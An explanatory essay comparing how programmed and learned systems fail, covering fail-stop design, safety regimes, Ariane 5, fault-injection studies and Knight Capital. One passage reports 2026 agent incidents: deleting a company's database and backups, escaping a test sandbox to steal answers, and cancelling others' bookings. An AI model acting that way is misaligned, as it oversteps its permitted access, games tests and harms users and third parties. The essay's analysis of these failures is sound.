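# Why learned systems keep acting where programmed machines would stop

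## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A fail-stop machine halts when something goes wrong, before its error can spread. A common claim about artificial intelligence is that machines are losing this property. On this view, machines that follow written rules tend to stop in conditions their designers didn't expect, while machines that learn from data keep acting.

A vending machine measures a coin's size, weight and metal and compares them with a list of coins that its designers entered. If the coin matches nothing on the list, the machine returns it and waits. An image classifier with ten classes, say ten kinds of animal, has no such way to reject a picture. Shown an eleventh kind, it computes ten scores, as it does for any picture, and reports the animal with the highest one. The vending machine's customer knows at once that the coin did not work, but the classifier's user gets the name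 of an animal, in the same form as a correct answer.

### Programmed and learned systems

The vending machine is a programmed system, which means people wrote its responses as explicit rules or code. The classifier is a learned system. Its responses come from parameters, which are adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to data or to a reward signal. Engineers supplied thousands of labeled pictures rather than a rule for recognizing a horse, and the procedure adjusted the parameters until the outputs mostly matched the labels.

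The purpose of training is generalization, which means good performance on inputs that were not among the training examples. Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a training distribution, P, which assigns a probability to each input the system might meet. If new inputs also come from P, the error rate on examples held back from training is a fair estimate of the error rate on new inputs. Inputs from a different distribution, Q, are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The model may still get them right, but the held-back examples no longer provide a basis for estimating how often.

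*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, illustrates the problem with a driverless train. The train's camera model may detect adults on the track accurately but miss children or unicyclists because the training data contained none. Training can also produce a different rule from the one people intended. Some object detectors have labeled dogs in snow as wolves and overlooked cows on beaches, because photographers tend to photograph a given animal against similar backgrounds and the models had learned to rely on the background. This shortcut works well as long as the inputs resemble the training photographs.

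Whether a system learned is a separate question from how general it is. *Narrow AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a narrow AI as one that can operate only in a relatively limited domain, such as chess or driving. The entry treats the difference between narrow and general as a matter of degree. It places large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, fairly far toward the general end because the domain of text is so large. The ten-class animal classifier also learned, and it does not stop even though it is very narrow. So if learned systems carry on where programmed ones halt, breadth cannot be the whole reason.

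### Faults in the machine and departures of the world

"Something goes wrong" can mean that the machine has an internal fault, such as a broken part or a bug in the code, or that every part works but the machine has met a situation its designers did not foresee.

The train in *Planning for Mistakes* can suffer all of these. A steel axle may break. Engineers can estimate the probability from its age and corrosion, and axles break largely independently of one another, so spare capacity helps. A software bug, by contrast, causes a failure only on the specific inputs that trigger it. Every copy of the program fails on those inputs, and even separately written versions of an algorithm often share similar bugs. The train can also fail to detect a unicyclist on the track even though the camera works, the code runs as written, and the model computes exactly what its parameters specify.

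Internal faults can be hard to distinguish from situations the engineers didn't expect, since someone might call the missing unicyclists a bug in the training set. A workable test is to ask how the problem would be repaired. It was an internal fault if engineers could fix it by restoring the machine to its design, and an unexpected situation if they would have to change the design or the data that stand in for one.

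The distinction matters because many ways of detecting a fault don't work for a departure. For example, a standard check runs two copies of a component and stops if they disagree. Two copies of the same obstacle detector will both miss the unicyclist, so they will agree and the check won't stop the machine. Training a second model on the same data may not help much either. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that such models tend to rely on the same spurious correlations and make similar mistakes. The claim that learned systems do not stop is mainly about departures, but much of its intuitive appeal comes from memories of frozen screens and crashed programs, many of which were internal faults.

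### The argument

In its full form the argument has four premises:

1. Programmed machines tend to halt when the world departs from what their designers expected.
2. Learned systems tend to keep producing outputs in the same circumstances.
3. The more widely a system generalizes, the more rarely it halts, and the more capable its continued action is.
4. Abstention (declining to answer or act, including asking for help) restores only part of what was lost when designers add it afterwards.

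The conclusion is that as learned and more general systems take over work from programmed ones, errors become less visible and potentially more harmful.

The argument that programmed machines tend to halt is that their rules cover only the situations their authors listed. But what a machine does outside those situations depends on its code. The vending machine returns an unknown coin because somebody wrote an instruction for coins that match nothing. It also rejects only coins that differ in ways it measures, so a foreign coin of nearly the right size, weight and metal will buy a drink. Halting is therefore at most a tendency, and only a count of real failures could show how strong it is.

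The classifier keeps producing outputs because it is a function that assigns ten scores to any image of the right dimensions, including an image of random static. It is still an open question whether those scores contain some sign that the input was unfamiliar. *Planning for Mistakes* gives some reason to hope they do, since models are generally more confident about data that resemble their training data, and a designer could tell the system to stop when confidence is low. The same chapter warns that highly confident predictions can also be wrong.

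The premise about wider generalization is harder to assess, because generalization also prevents errors. A detector that has learned to recognize people on any kind of vehicle will not miss the unicyclist. Nobody has to deny this to accept the premise, which concerns the errors that remain. Its best support comes from agents, systems that take a goal and carry out many steps toward it with real accounts and permissions. The security researchers Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, collect three incidents from that year:

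- In April a company's agent hit a snag in a routine task, tried to solve it, and ended up deleting the company's database and all of its backups.
- In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment. The model broke out onto the open internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers.
- An agent whose case came to light in August got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

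An ordinary booking form would have reported that the class was full and stopped. A simple script that met the April snag would probably have exited with an error message. In each incident, the agent treated an obstacle that could have stopped a less capable program as another problem to solve, which is the mechanism the premise describes. But the three incidents were picked for their effect, so they cannot show how common this is. They also leave out the many times an agent got around a snag as its user would have wished.

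The incidents also widen the idea of a departure. The gym agent met a full class, which is a common situation, unlike the strange inputs that fool an image classifier. But its user had not foreseen that "book me in" would need a clause about other people's places. In an earlier article, *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Raghavan and Schneier had proposed a measure of this gap between what an agent does and what the person really meant. They start from the premise that instructions are always underspecified, since nobody can list every caveat and exception. People manage anyway, because a competent listener usually knows enough of the context to guess right, or knows to ask.

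Asking is a form of abstention, and it is a better model for a capable machine than the vending machine's flat refusal because it interrupts the work only where the instructions don't say what to do. Designers can add some abstention to a system that lacks it. For example, a train can stop relying on its obstacle detector when the camera image is very dark or blurred. But *Planning for Mistakes* states that a wrong prediction is usually hard to detect directly. If another component could detect wrong predictions reliably, the model might be unnecessary. Checks therefore tend to rely on indirect signs. If a learned model sets the train's speed, a separate controller can watch a gyro sensor and brake when the train leans too far in a curve. Such checks miss wrong decisions that produce no lean or other monitored sign. The share they miss will differ from system to system, so the premise about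 abstention needs figures to support it.

A halt is more visible than a wrong output, which people can notice only if they have some independent idea of the right one. Average accuracy does not help much in finding such errors. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector that is 99.99 percent accurate but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would think the system was excellent.

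How much harm an error does depends on what the output controls. A user can dismiss a bad suggested email reply at a glance, but the same kind of error in a self-driving train can kill someone. The conclusion is therefore only that the errors are potentially more harmful. Agents matter so much to the argument because they act on their outputs without waiting for a person to read them.

### An early version, offered as an objection

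The contrast is older than today's agents. One version appeared in an internet forum discussion of a September 2013 essay about superintelligent machines. The essay argued that such a machine might understand perfectly well what its makers wanted and still not act on it. Its makers would have had to build in its goals before it was clever enough to understand them, and later understanding would not by itself replace those goals with better ones.

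A critic of this reasoning replied by comparing narrow and general AI. He wrote that narrow AI fails to do what people intend when it is broken, for instance because it mismanages memory. It then "crashes, freezes or halts", generally in a way that harms its own functioning. A self-driving car that fails at driving usually goes into a safe mode and stops, or crashes. In his description of his opponents' view, general AI fails unless someone has proved mathematically that it will protect human values. When it fails, it still works superbly, with all its intended abilities intact, but it does something catastrophic with them.

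He meant the second description to sound absurd. A machine able to overpower humanity would need an enormous number of things to go right in its construction. Its makers intend its abilities as much as its goals, so he expected their mistakes to damage both, leaving a badly made machine too defective to be a great danger. He also argued that each generation of software had been better than the last at understanding and doing what people mean, and he saw no reason for a sudden reversal. He still expected AI to be extremely dangerous in the hands of people with bad intentions, and he said he would agree with his opponents if he believed that a machine could make itself superhumanly powerful in a very short time.

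The other participants replied mainly by distinguishing two meanings of "error". A false belief about the world hinders whatever a system is doing, so a capable system has a reason to correct it. A goal that its makers didn't intend doesn't hinder the system, because the system measures its success by that goal. One participant imagined a program meant to move a tennis racket to meet a ball. It calculates the ball's path correctly, but a single wrong instruction makes it always avoid the ball, so improving its physics would only make it better at avoiding the ball.

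They also criticized his picture of narrow AI. One reply described a spreadsheet whose arithmetic is slightly off, far down in the binary digits. It keeps running and gives wrong answers without detecting an error. Another participant said the statement about narrow AI looked like a tautology, because if failing means being broken, failure harms the machine's functioning by definition.

The replies succeed logically. The tennis program, though narrow and programmed, shows that a mistake can defeat a system's purpose while leaving all its abilities intact. But the critic also asked how likely such mistakes are, which a thought experiment cannot establish. Researchers now study this question experimentally in learned systems under the name "goal misgeneralization", which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

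The 2026 incidents are also relevant to the critic's question, though they are far milder than the catastrophe he was mocking. The agents were skilled enough to get past obstacles, and they used that skill in ways their users or developers did not want. Raghavan and Schneier draw almost the same contrast, without his irony. They say software usually fails by freezing, crashing or getting stuck, while AI agents increasingly fail by continuing down a path that people do not want. The spreadsheet counts against their version as much as against his. They give no figures on how often ordinary software stops when it fails and how often it carries on with a wrong answer.

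## Fail-stop, fail-safe and fail-operational design

The term "fail-stop" comes from engineers who build computers for aircraft and factories, who were working on undetected errors like the spreadsheet's decades before learned systems became common. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before its effects become visible. A processor that sends out a wrong result and halts a second later is not fail-stop.

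### The three properties of a fail-stop processor

A year later Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, defined such a processor by three properties:

- Halt on Failure: the processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- Failure Status: any other processor can detect that this one has failed and therefore halted.
- Stable Storage: part of the processor's memory survives every failure, and other processors can always read it. The rest of the memory is private and disappears when the processor fails.

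Suppose a processor controlling the filling of a chemical tank fails just after opening the inlet valve. Halt on Failure prevents it from sending a false reading of the tank's level to the rest of the plant. But the tank is still filling, so a second processor has to take over. To do that, it uses Failure Status to detect the failure and Stable Storage to determine that the valve is open.

With all three properties, a job that needs N processors and has to survive f failures requires N + f of them. The remaining processors divide up the work of any that halt. This doesn't work with ordinary processors, because a broken one may send bad data to the healthy ones.

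By this definition, most everyday crashes are not fail-stop. A frozen laptop has halted, but its unsaved work is lost, and another computer on the network may not be able to tell whether the laptop is frozen or busy.

### Building one from ordinary processors

Schneider wrote that real processors have none of the three properties and that most are "not even good approximations" of a fail-stop processor. He found this disappointing because many published methods for building reliable systems assumed fail-stop processors. A perfect one is impossible with finite hardware, since enough simultaneous failures could disable every check. He therefore designed an approximation, the k-fail-stop processor, which is a group of ordinary processors that behaves like one fail-stop processor as long as no more than k of its components fail.

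The construction works as follows:

1. A set of k + 1 processors runs the program, each with its own copy.
2. Another 2k + 1 processors each keep a copy of the stable storage.
3. When the program reaches a point where it saves a result, every program processor sends a write request to all the storage processors. Results can leave the group only through stable storage, so this is the only place that needs a check.
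4. The storage processors run an agreement protocol, which ensures that all the working ones have the same set of requests. Without it, a faulty program processor could send different values to different storage processors, and their copies would drift apart.
5. Each storage processor checks that it has exactly one request from each of the k + 1 program processors and that all the requests are identical. If they are, it writes the value.
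6. If a request is missing or different, the storage processor writes nothing. It sets a stored variable called "failed" to true and sends a halt message to the program processors. A working program processor halts when it has received this message from at least k + 1 storage processors.

Any other group can find out whether this one has halted by reading the variable "failed".

For k = 1, the group has five processors: two program processors, A and B, and three storage processors. (Schneider's paper gives the total as 3k + 1, but k + 1 and 2k + 1 add up to 3k + 2.) Suppose the program calculates how far to open a valve. A gets the correct answer, 40 percent, but a hardware fault in B produces 90. The storage processors receive conflicting requests, so they write neither value and signal both program processors to halt.

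A halts even though it is healthy, because two differing answers give no majority. The storage processors cannot tell which answer is right, and they don't need to. A can run diagnostic tests afterwards and, if it passes, return to service in a new group. B may be too badly damaged to obey the halt message and may go on calculating, but this does no harm because the storage processors now ignore all write requests from the group. "Halting" here means that the group produces no more output, even if a faulty part of it is still running.

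If one of the three storage processors has a fault, the work continues without a halt, because readers accept a stored value only if at least two copies agree on it, and two good copies remain. Storage needs more copies than the program does because two copies are enough to detect a fault, but three are needed to outvote a faulty copy.

The guarantee for k = 1 covers a single failure. If A and B both break and request 90, the storage processors find two identical requests and write the wrong value. Two faulty storage processors could likewise outvote the good one. The system may still halt after such failures, but the design no longer guarantees it.

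The guarantee also assumes that the processors fail independently. That is reasonable when circuits wear out in separate machines, but not when the program contains a mistake, because A and B run the same program. If a wrong instruction turns 40 into 90, both will request 90 even though their hardware is working correctly. The construction therefore misses the error, just as the two identical obstacle detectors both miss a unicyclist.

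Even this limited protection takes many processors, and Schneider judged his own construction "perhaps too expensive for all but the most demanding applications". A job that needs ten processors and has to survive one failure requires eleven groups of five, or 55 processors. Programs usually save results only occasionally, so three fast storage processors may be able to serve all eleven groups, which reduces the total to 25. The alternative, which Schneider calls the state machine approach, is to run every part of the job on three processors and take the majority answer. That requires 30 processors, but a single failure never interrupts the work.

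Cheaper designs rely on assumptions about how components usually fail, which can go out of date. A paper from the late 1970s, *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, rejected the standard model, in which a faulty circuit line is stuck at one or zero, because large chips could fail in far more complicated ways. Kalayappan and Sarangi (2013) write that faults have become "far more insidious" since early designers assumed that a processor would stop completely on an error. In the mid-1990s, for example, transient faults from cosmic rays and alpha particles became a prominent concern. A particle can flip a single bit and leave the processor running normally with a wrong number in it. IBM responded by adding a spare pipeline to its mainframe processors to run the same computation a second time.

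All of this concerns hardware. Whether a program with a bug halts in time is a separate question, which researchers have answered by measurement.

### Telling a dead processor from a slow one

Schneider's design needs synchronized clocks and a network that delivers messages within a known time. Many networks offer neither. An asynchronous system has no common clock and no limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a processor may run. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) showed that fail-stop cannot be implemented in such a system if crashes are possible.

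Their result is stronger than it may sound, because they take for granted much of what Schneider had to build. They assume that a process (a running program) fails only by crashing, so it never sends wrong data, and they leave out stable storage. They require only that every surviving process eventually detects each crash and that no process ever "detects" a crash that hasn't happened.

A crashed process and a very slow one look the same from outside. If nothing has arrived from a process for ten seconds, it may have crashed, or its message may arrive in the eleventh. A process that stops waiting after a fixed time will sometimes mistake a slow process for a crashed one, but it has to stop waiting at some point to detect real crashes. The formal proof uses an earlier theorem that no method can guarantee that processes in an asynchronous system will agree on a value if one of them may crash.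 A perfect crash detector would make such agreement possible, so one cannot exist in an asynchronous system.

Sabel and Marzullo offer a substitute they call simulated fail-stop. It allows false detections but ensures that any process declared dead eventually crashes. With some further rules about the order of messages, no process inside the system can detect that it isn't running under true fail-stop, though an outside observer might. If the processes elect a leader, for instance, there may be two leaders for a while without any process being able to detect it. That may be harmless in a database, but it is more likely to cause harm if both leaders control the same valve.

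The theorem rules out certainty only where delays have no limit. Engineers can avoid the problem by building a network with guaranteed delivery times, as designers of control systems often do. On an ordinary network, they have to choose how long to wait and accept some false alarms.

### Why stopping requires a safe state

Torres-Pomales (2015), in *Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical Computer-Based Systems*, distinguishes passive failures, in which a system does not perform a function, from active failures, in which it performs the function incorrectly. He writes that a safety-critical system should work properly or stop rather than behave arbitrarily. Stopping is preferable to a wrong output because the designers of the surrounding system know what they have to plan for, but it may still be disastrous if people depend on the function.

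Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, separate the question of whether a system still works from the question of whether it is safe. They found that many publications on automated vehicles used terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without defining them, and that the definitions in others overlapped or conflicted. Their own definitions start from the safe state, a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults f, they give the system a value o(f):

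- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide the function
- o(f) = −1 otherwise

A system with o(f) = 0 is fail-safe for those faults. It gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps the risk acceptable. A system with o(f) = 1 is fail-operational if it performs at least as well as a fault-free system is expected to, and fail-degraded if it performs less well but still safely. For example, a car engine's limp-home mode is fail-degraded because it lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. A system with o(f) = −1 is fail-unsafe.

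These labels apply to particular combinations of faults. To call a whole system fail-safe without qualification, its designers would have to know every possible combination and have covered each one. Stolte and colleagues call this "challenging to say the least".

The older computing literature defines these terms somewhat differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) defines a fail-stop system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they do is about as large as the benefit of correct service. Under these definitions, neither property implies the other. A program that recommends films may be fail-safe although it never halts, because a bad recommendation does little harm. A heart-lung machine that halts cleanly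 at every error is fail-stop but not fail-safe.

A railway signal shows how a designer can make stopping safe. If the signaling computer detects a fault, it can turn every signal red, and the trains stop. Even a complete loss of power need not be dangerous, since railway rules generally require drivers to treat a dark signal as red. The system is safe when the trains are stationary, so reaching that state depends on the drivers and the brakes as well as the computer.

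Lifts work on a similar principle. Springs press the brake shut, and electric current holds it open, so a power cut stops the car. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, describes removing energy as a fundamental safety principle for industrial machines, but rules it out where losing energy would itself create a hazard, for example where a clamp would release a tool.

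An airliner's safe state is parked on the ground, but an airliner in flight can't get there without its flight controls. A safe state is therefore useful only if the system can reach it with whatever still works after the failure. The same problem arises when a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and the nearest safe place is the roadside.

The system also has to reach the safe state in time. Torres-Pomales uses "time to criticality" for the interval between a failure and the moment when the situation becomes unsafe. He cites a design requirement that a car's electronic steering system may be out of service for at most 50 milliseconds, which is far too short for a driver to react. Lala and Harper, in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, describe a group of systems, including electronic flight controls and engine controls, that need correct control inputs every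 10 to 100 milliseconds. The highest acceptable probability of failure per hour for these systems ranges from about one in ten thousand to one in ten billion, depending on whether the application is military or civil. The stricter limit is equivalent to an average of one failure in more than a million years of continuous operation.

The main regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | What triggers it | What the system does next | What it costs | Where it suits |
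|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | An error inside a component | Halts before the error gets out, and leaves a sign of the failure and a saved state | Duplicate hardware, and a delay while another component takes over | A processor in a group whose other members can do its work |
| Fail-safe | A fault that makes it too risky to continue | Gives up its function and moves to a safe state | Delayed trains, or passengers waiting in a stopped lift | Railway signals and lifts |
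| Fail-degraded | A fault that leaves enough performance for safe operation | Continues more slowly or with tighter limits | Lower performance, and the work of deciding which faults are tolerable | A car engine in limp-home mode |
| Fail-operational | A fault in a part whose work other parts can cover | Continues at normal performance | Redundant parts that don't all fail together | Flight control |

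One machine often combines several of these regimes, and whether a component can halt safely depends on the system around it. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors, A and B, that push the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism makes it go slack, so that it neither pushes the rack nor resists its movement. If motor B can supply all the force the car normally needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B is too weak even for that, the steering is fail-unsafe, although motor A behaves the same way in all three cases.

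Even where stopping is safe, it can undermine safety if the lost production gives people a reason to tamper with the safety equipment. According to ZVEI, the rule in factories has been to stop as quickly as possible when a monitor detects a fault, and one stop may shut down an entire production process. ZVEI therefore proposes that a machine should be able to continue for a limited time after certain faults, for example to finish its current step. This requires an extra part, a "decision-maker" that determines whether a detected fault is tolerable. Its errors could stop production unnecessarily or lead to someone getting hurt.

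In their definitions, Stolte and colleagues assume that the system's specification is sufficient and that the designers have fully considered the limits of the technology. Their regimes describe what happens when a part develops a fault, but offer little guidance for a large class of problems in which a machine without any fault meets conditions its specification left out.

### Ariane 5: two units that stopped as specified

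On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its flight path less than 40 seconds after the ignition sequence began, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software. One was a back-up, which the main computer was to switch to if the active unit failed.

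Both units were running a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4, the previous rocket. On Ariane 4, it had let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. The engineers kept it on Ariane 5 so that the two rockets would have the same software.

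The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number had always stayed within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large to convert. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They had reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, but nobody had checked the velocity number, which was one of the three, against Ariane 5's trajectory.

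The specification required a unit, after any error of this kind, to signal the failure to the other computers, record the circumstances in permanent memory and shut down its processor. The back-up unit stopped first. The active unit stopped about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit also sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until the force of the air tore it apart, and its self-destruct system fired.

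The units were fail-stop in the loose sense that they stopped on an error, as their designers had specified, but they fell short of Schneider's properties. The processor halted, but it had already sent out diagnostic data that another computer acted on. The unit was supposed to signal its failure, yet the main computer kept using its output. The permanent memory survived the explosion and helped the investigators, but it did not hold what another unit would have needed to continue. Restarting was not an option either because, as the Board notes, orientation is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

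A cleaner halt would not have saved the flight. The Board concluded that the loss was inevitable once both units had failed, because the rocket no longer had correct guidance information. Switching off the guidance could not have put the rocket in a safe state. The self-destruct system did reduce the danger to people on the ground, and the debris fell mostly on swamp and savanna. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, the guidance was designed to be fail-operational if one unit failed, but it was fail-unsafe if both did.

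The designers had not planned for both units failing together because they were thinking about broken hardware. The Board describes a culture in the Ariane program of addressing only random hardware failures. Such a failure would probably have affected only one unit, so shutting that unit down made sense. But the hardware of both units was working, and restoring them to their design would only have restored the error. Judged by how one would repair it, the problem was therefore a situation the engineers had not expected.

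Ariane 5 is therefore an example of a programmed machine that halted when conditions differed from what its designers expected, but it halted because its specification required it to. If the conversion had silently produced a wrong number instead, the rocket would probably have flown on, since nothing after lift-off needed the result. This does not justify silent errors in general, because the nozzles turned in response to wrong data that reached the main computer a moment after the halt.

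The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's public response, announced that the alignment routine would be off after lift-off and that a detected fault would no longer shut down the processor. But an estimate from a broken sensor may be worse than none. The Board also advised the engineers to confine errors to the task in which they occur, wherever this is technically feasible, which largely avoids having to choose between a doubtful estimate and none. On flight 501, this would have stopped an unneeded calculation and left the measurements of the rocket's orientation running.

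## How often programmed machines actually halt

The Ariane 5 units shut down on an error because their specification required it. How often other programmed machines do the same depends on how their code handles errors and how often real errors trigger that code.

### What makes a program stop

Suppose a bank stores each balance as a whole number of cents in 32 binary digits. The usual format holds at most 2,147,483,647 cents, or $21,474,836.47. If a customer with $21,474,836.40 deposits ten cents, the correct sum is three cents over that limit. In many programming languages the result then wraps around to the other end of the range, and the new balance is −$21,474,836.46. The program stores this figure, prints a receipt and processes the next transaction.

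In a language that treats overflow as an error, the same addition raises an exception, which interrupts the program's normal sequence and transfers control to a handler, if there is one. A handler is code for dealing with the problem. A good one would reject the deposit and leave the balance unchanged. The program terminates if it has no handler, but carries on if the handler does nothing.

Both versions of the bank's program follow explicit rules that people wrote. Many processors set a flag when an addition overflows, but the flag has no effect unless an instruction tests it.

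Programs and computers have several other mechanisms that can force a stop, and most of them would miss the negative balance:

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Would it catch the negative balance? |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | A value of the wrong kind, such as text in place of a number | No, because the balance is still a whole number |
| Range check | A value outside limits that a programmer set | Only if the limits exclude it, which is harder if the bank allows overdrafts |
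| Assertion | A condition that a programmer wrote into the code turns out to be false | Yes, if the condition is that a deposit never lowers a balance |
| Unhandled exception | An operation signals an error and no code deals with it | Yes, if the language signals overflow |
| Memory protection | The program tries to use memory that the operating system has not given it | No, because the wrong number goes to the right place |
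| Watchdog timer | The program fails to reset a clock in time, usually because it is stuck | No, because the program is still running normally |

Each mechanism responds only to a condition that a programmer, language designer or hardware engineer chose in advance. Memory protection and watchdog timers are useful because they work without any knowledge of banking, but for the same reason they can't detect an incorrect account balance.

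### Counting halts in a database

In 1998 two computer scientists at the University of Michigan measured how often a faulty program stops before it does lasting damage. They put bugs into Postgres, a large database program, while it processed a standard set of banking transactions. Their 13 types of fault included random changes to bits in memory, deleted instructions, and imitations of common programming mistakes, such as running a loop once too often or releasing memory that is still in use. They collected 650 runs, 50 for each type, counting only those in which at least one fault took effect. To make that more likely, they put five faults into most runs.

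To find out what the faults had changed, the researchers simulated an entire workstation and ran the database on it twice, once with the faults and once without. The simulation made the runs exactly repeatable, so any difference between them came from the faults. If the faulty run left the disk in a state that matched none of the recorded states of the fault-free run, they counted the faulty run as a violation of fail-stop behavior.

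Postgres or the operating system detected an error and halted the program in 55 percent of the runs. In 44 percent the program ran to completion, and in the remaining 1 percent it went into an endless loop. The researchers had changed Postgres to halt after any warning. The standard version prints a warning after a minor error and continues, so it would probably have halted less often.

In 46 runs (7 percent of the total, and about one in eight of those that halted), Postgres wrote wrong data to the disk before it detected the error and stopped. Loops that ran one time too many caused this most frequently, in 8 of 50 runs, while errors in locking shared data never did. The runs that wrote wrong data also tended to continue longer after the fault took effect, executing a median of 13.8 million instructions, compared with 4.3 million for runs overall.

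Databases can partly remedy this by grouping changes into transactions. If the program stops in the middle of a transaction, the database can undo all the changes in it. When the researchers undid unfinished transactions, the violations fell from 46 to 15, or 2 percent. In most of those 15 runs, the program had kept going long enough to complete the transaction containing the wrong data.

In the 44 percent of runs that finished, the faults were mostly harmless, at least to the stored data. For example, a fault may put a wrong value into a variable that the program overwrites before using. In every run except the 46 violations, the disk ended in a state that the good run had passed through. But the researchers compared only the contents of memory and disk, and judged violations by the disk alone. A wrong figure that appeared on a screen but never reached the disk would not have counted as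 a violation.

### Faults that made a difference

In 2002 the same two researchers published a larger experiment that separated harmless faults from harmful ones. They used Postgres, a text editor called nvi and a spreadsheet program called oleo. They discarded every run that finished with the correct result, which left only 3 to 4 percent of the runs into which they had put a fault. They repeated the procedure until they had 400 runs for each program that had either crashed or finished with a wrong result. With each program's own method of saving and recovering data, the outcomes were:

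| Program | Crashed with its saved data intact | Crashed after saving wrong data | Finished with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvi (text editor) | 290 | 74 | 36 |
| Postgres (database) | 373 | 3 | 24 |
| oleo (spreadsheet) | 309 | 3 | 88 |

These figures are fairly good evidence that programmed machines tend to halt. When a bug made a difference, the three programs crashed in 78 to 94 percent of cases. Finishing with a wrong result, which one participant in the 2013 forum discussion had imagined, was more than three times as common in the spreadsheet (oleo) as in the database (Postgres). The researchers attributed the difference to error checking. Postgres has a great deal of it because database users want the program to stop before it damages their data, whereas oleo apparently has very little.

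The researchers also put faults into the operating system underneath the three programs. Only 30 of 1,150 runs, less than 3 percent, saved wrong data or finished with a wrong result, compared with 19 percent for faults in the programs themselves. An application communicates with the operating system mainly through system calls, a limited set of requests such as "read this file". Because this interface is narrow and the programs use it fairly rarely, a faulty operating system often crashed before its errors could reach the programs.

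These experiments measured the effects of bugs, though, while the premise is about situations the designers did not expect. A bug often corrupts a program's internal state, so that it may look for data at a meaningless address and set off memory protection. An unforeseen situation leaves the code intact and may arrive as well-formed input. The 1998 paper mentions a fault that makes a bank balance wrong by one dollar, where the program would go through exactly the same instructions as before. Many unforeseen situations resemble that fault more than they resemble a bad address, so the crash rates probably overstate how often programs stop in them.

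### Programs that carried on

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the SEC, described the causes in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

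In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When the market opened, the setting activated Power Peg on that server, and without its counter it kept sending orders. It made about 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares, in response to 212 customer orders.

Knight had several checks that might have stopped the router, but none of them did:

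- Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.
- The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control connected the limit to the sending of orders.
- The router had a price limit for orders far from the market price, but it did not apply to orders like these, which customers had placed before the opening.
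- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

People trying to fix the problem then made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC criticized Knight for having no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build such a stop.

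The missing copy was an internal fault if faults are classified by how they would be repaired, because installing the intended code on the eighth server would have fixed it. But the old code ran exactly as written, in circumstances its programmers had not foreseen, and none of its rules made it stop.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness. Its flight software included a function called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the left sensor's reading rose to about 75 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the right sensor showed about 15. An airliner cannot climb at 75 degrees to the airflow, so even a simple range check could have rejected the reading. MCAS acted on it and repeatedly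 pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed. A Lion Air 737 MAX had also crashed in October 2018, after its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The sensor failures were internal faults of the aircraft, but the software did what its designers had specified. The designers had not adequately planned for a false reading that would activate MCAS repeatedly while the crew dealt with several other warnings. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by too much. It also allows MCAS to activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large. The revised software is still programmed, but it stops in a situation where the original continued.

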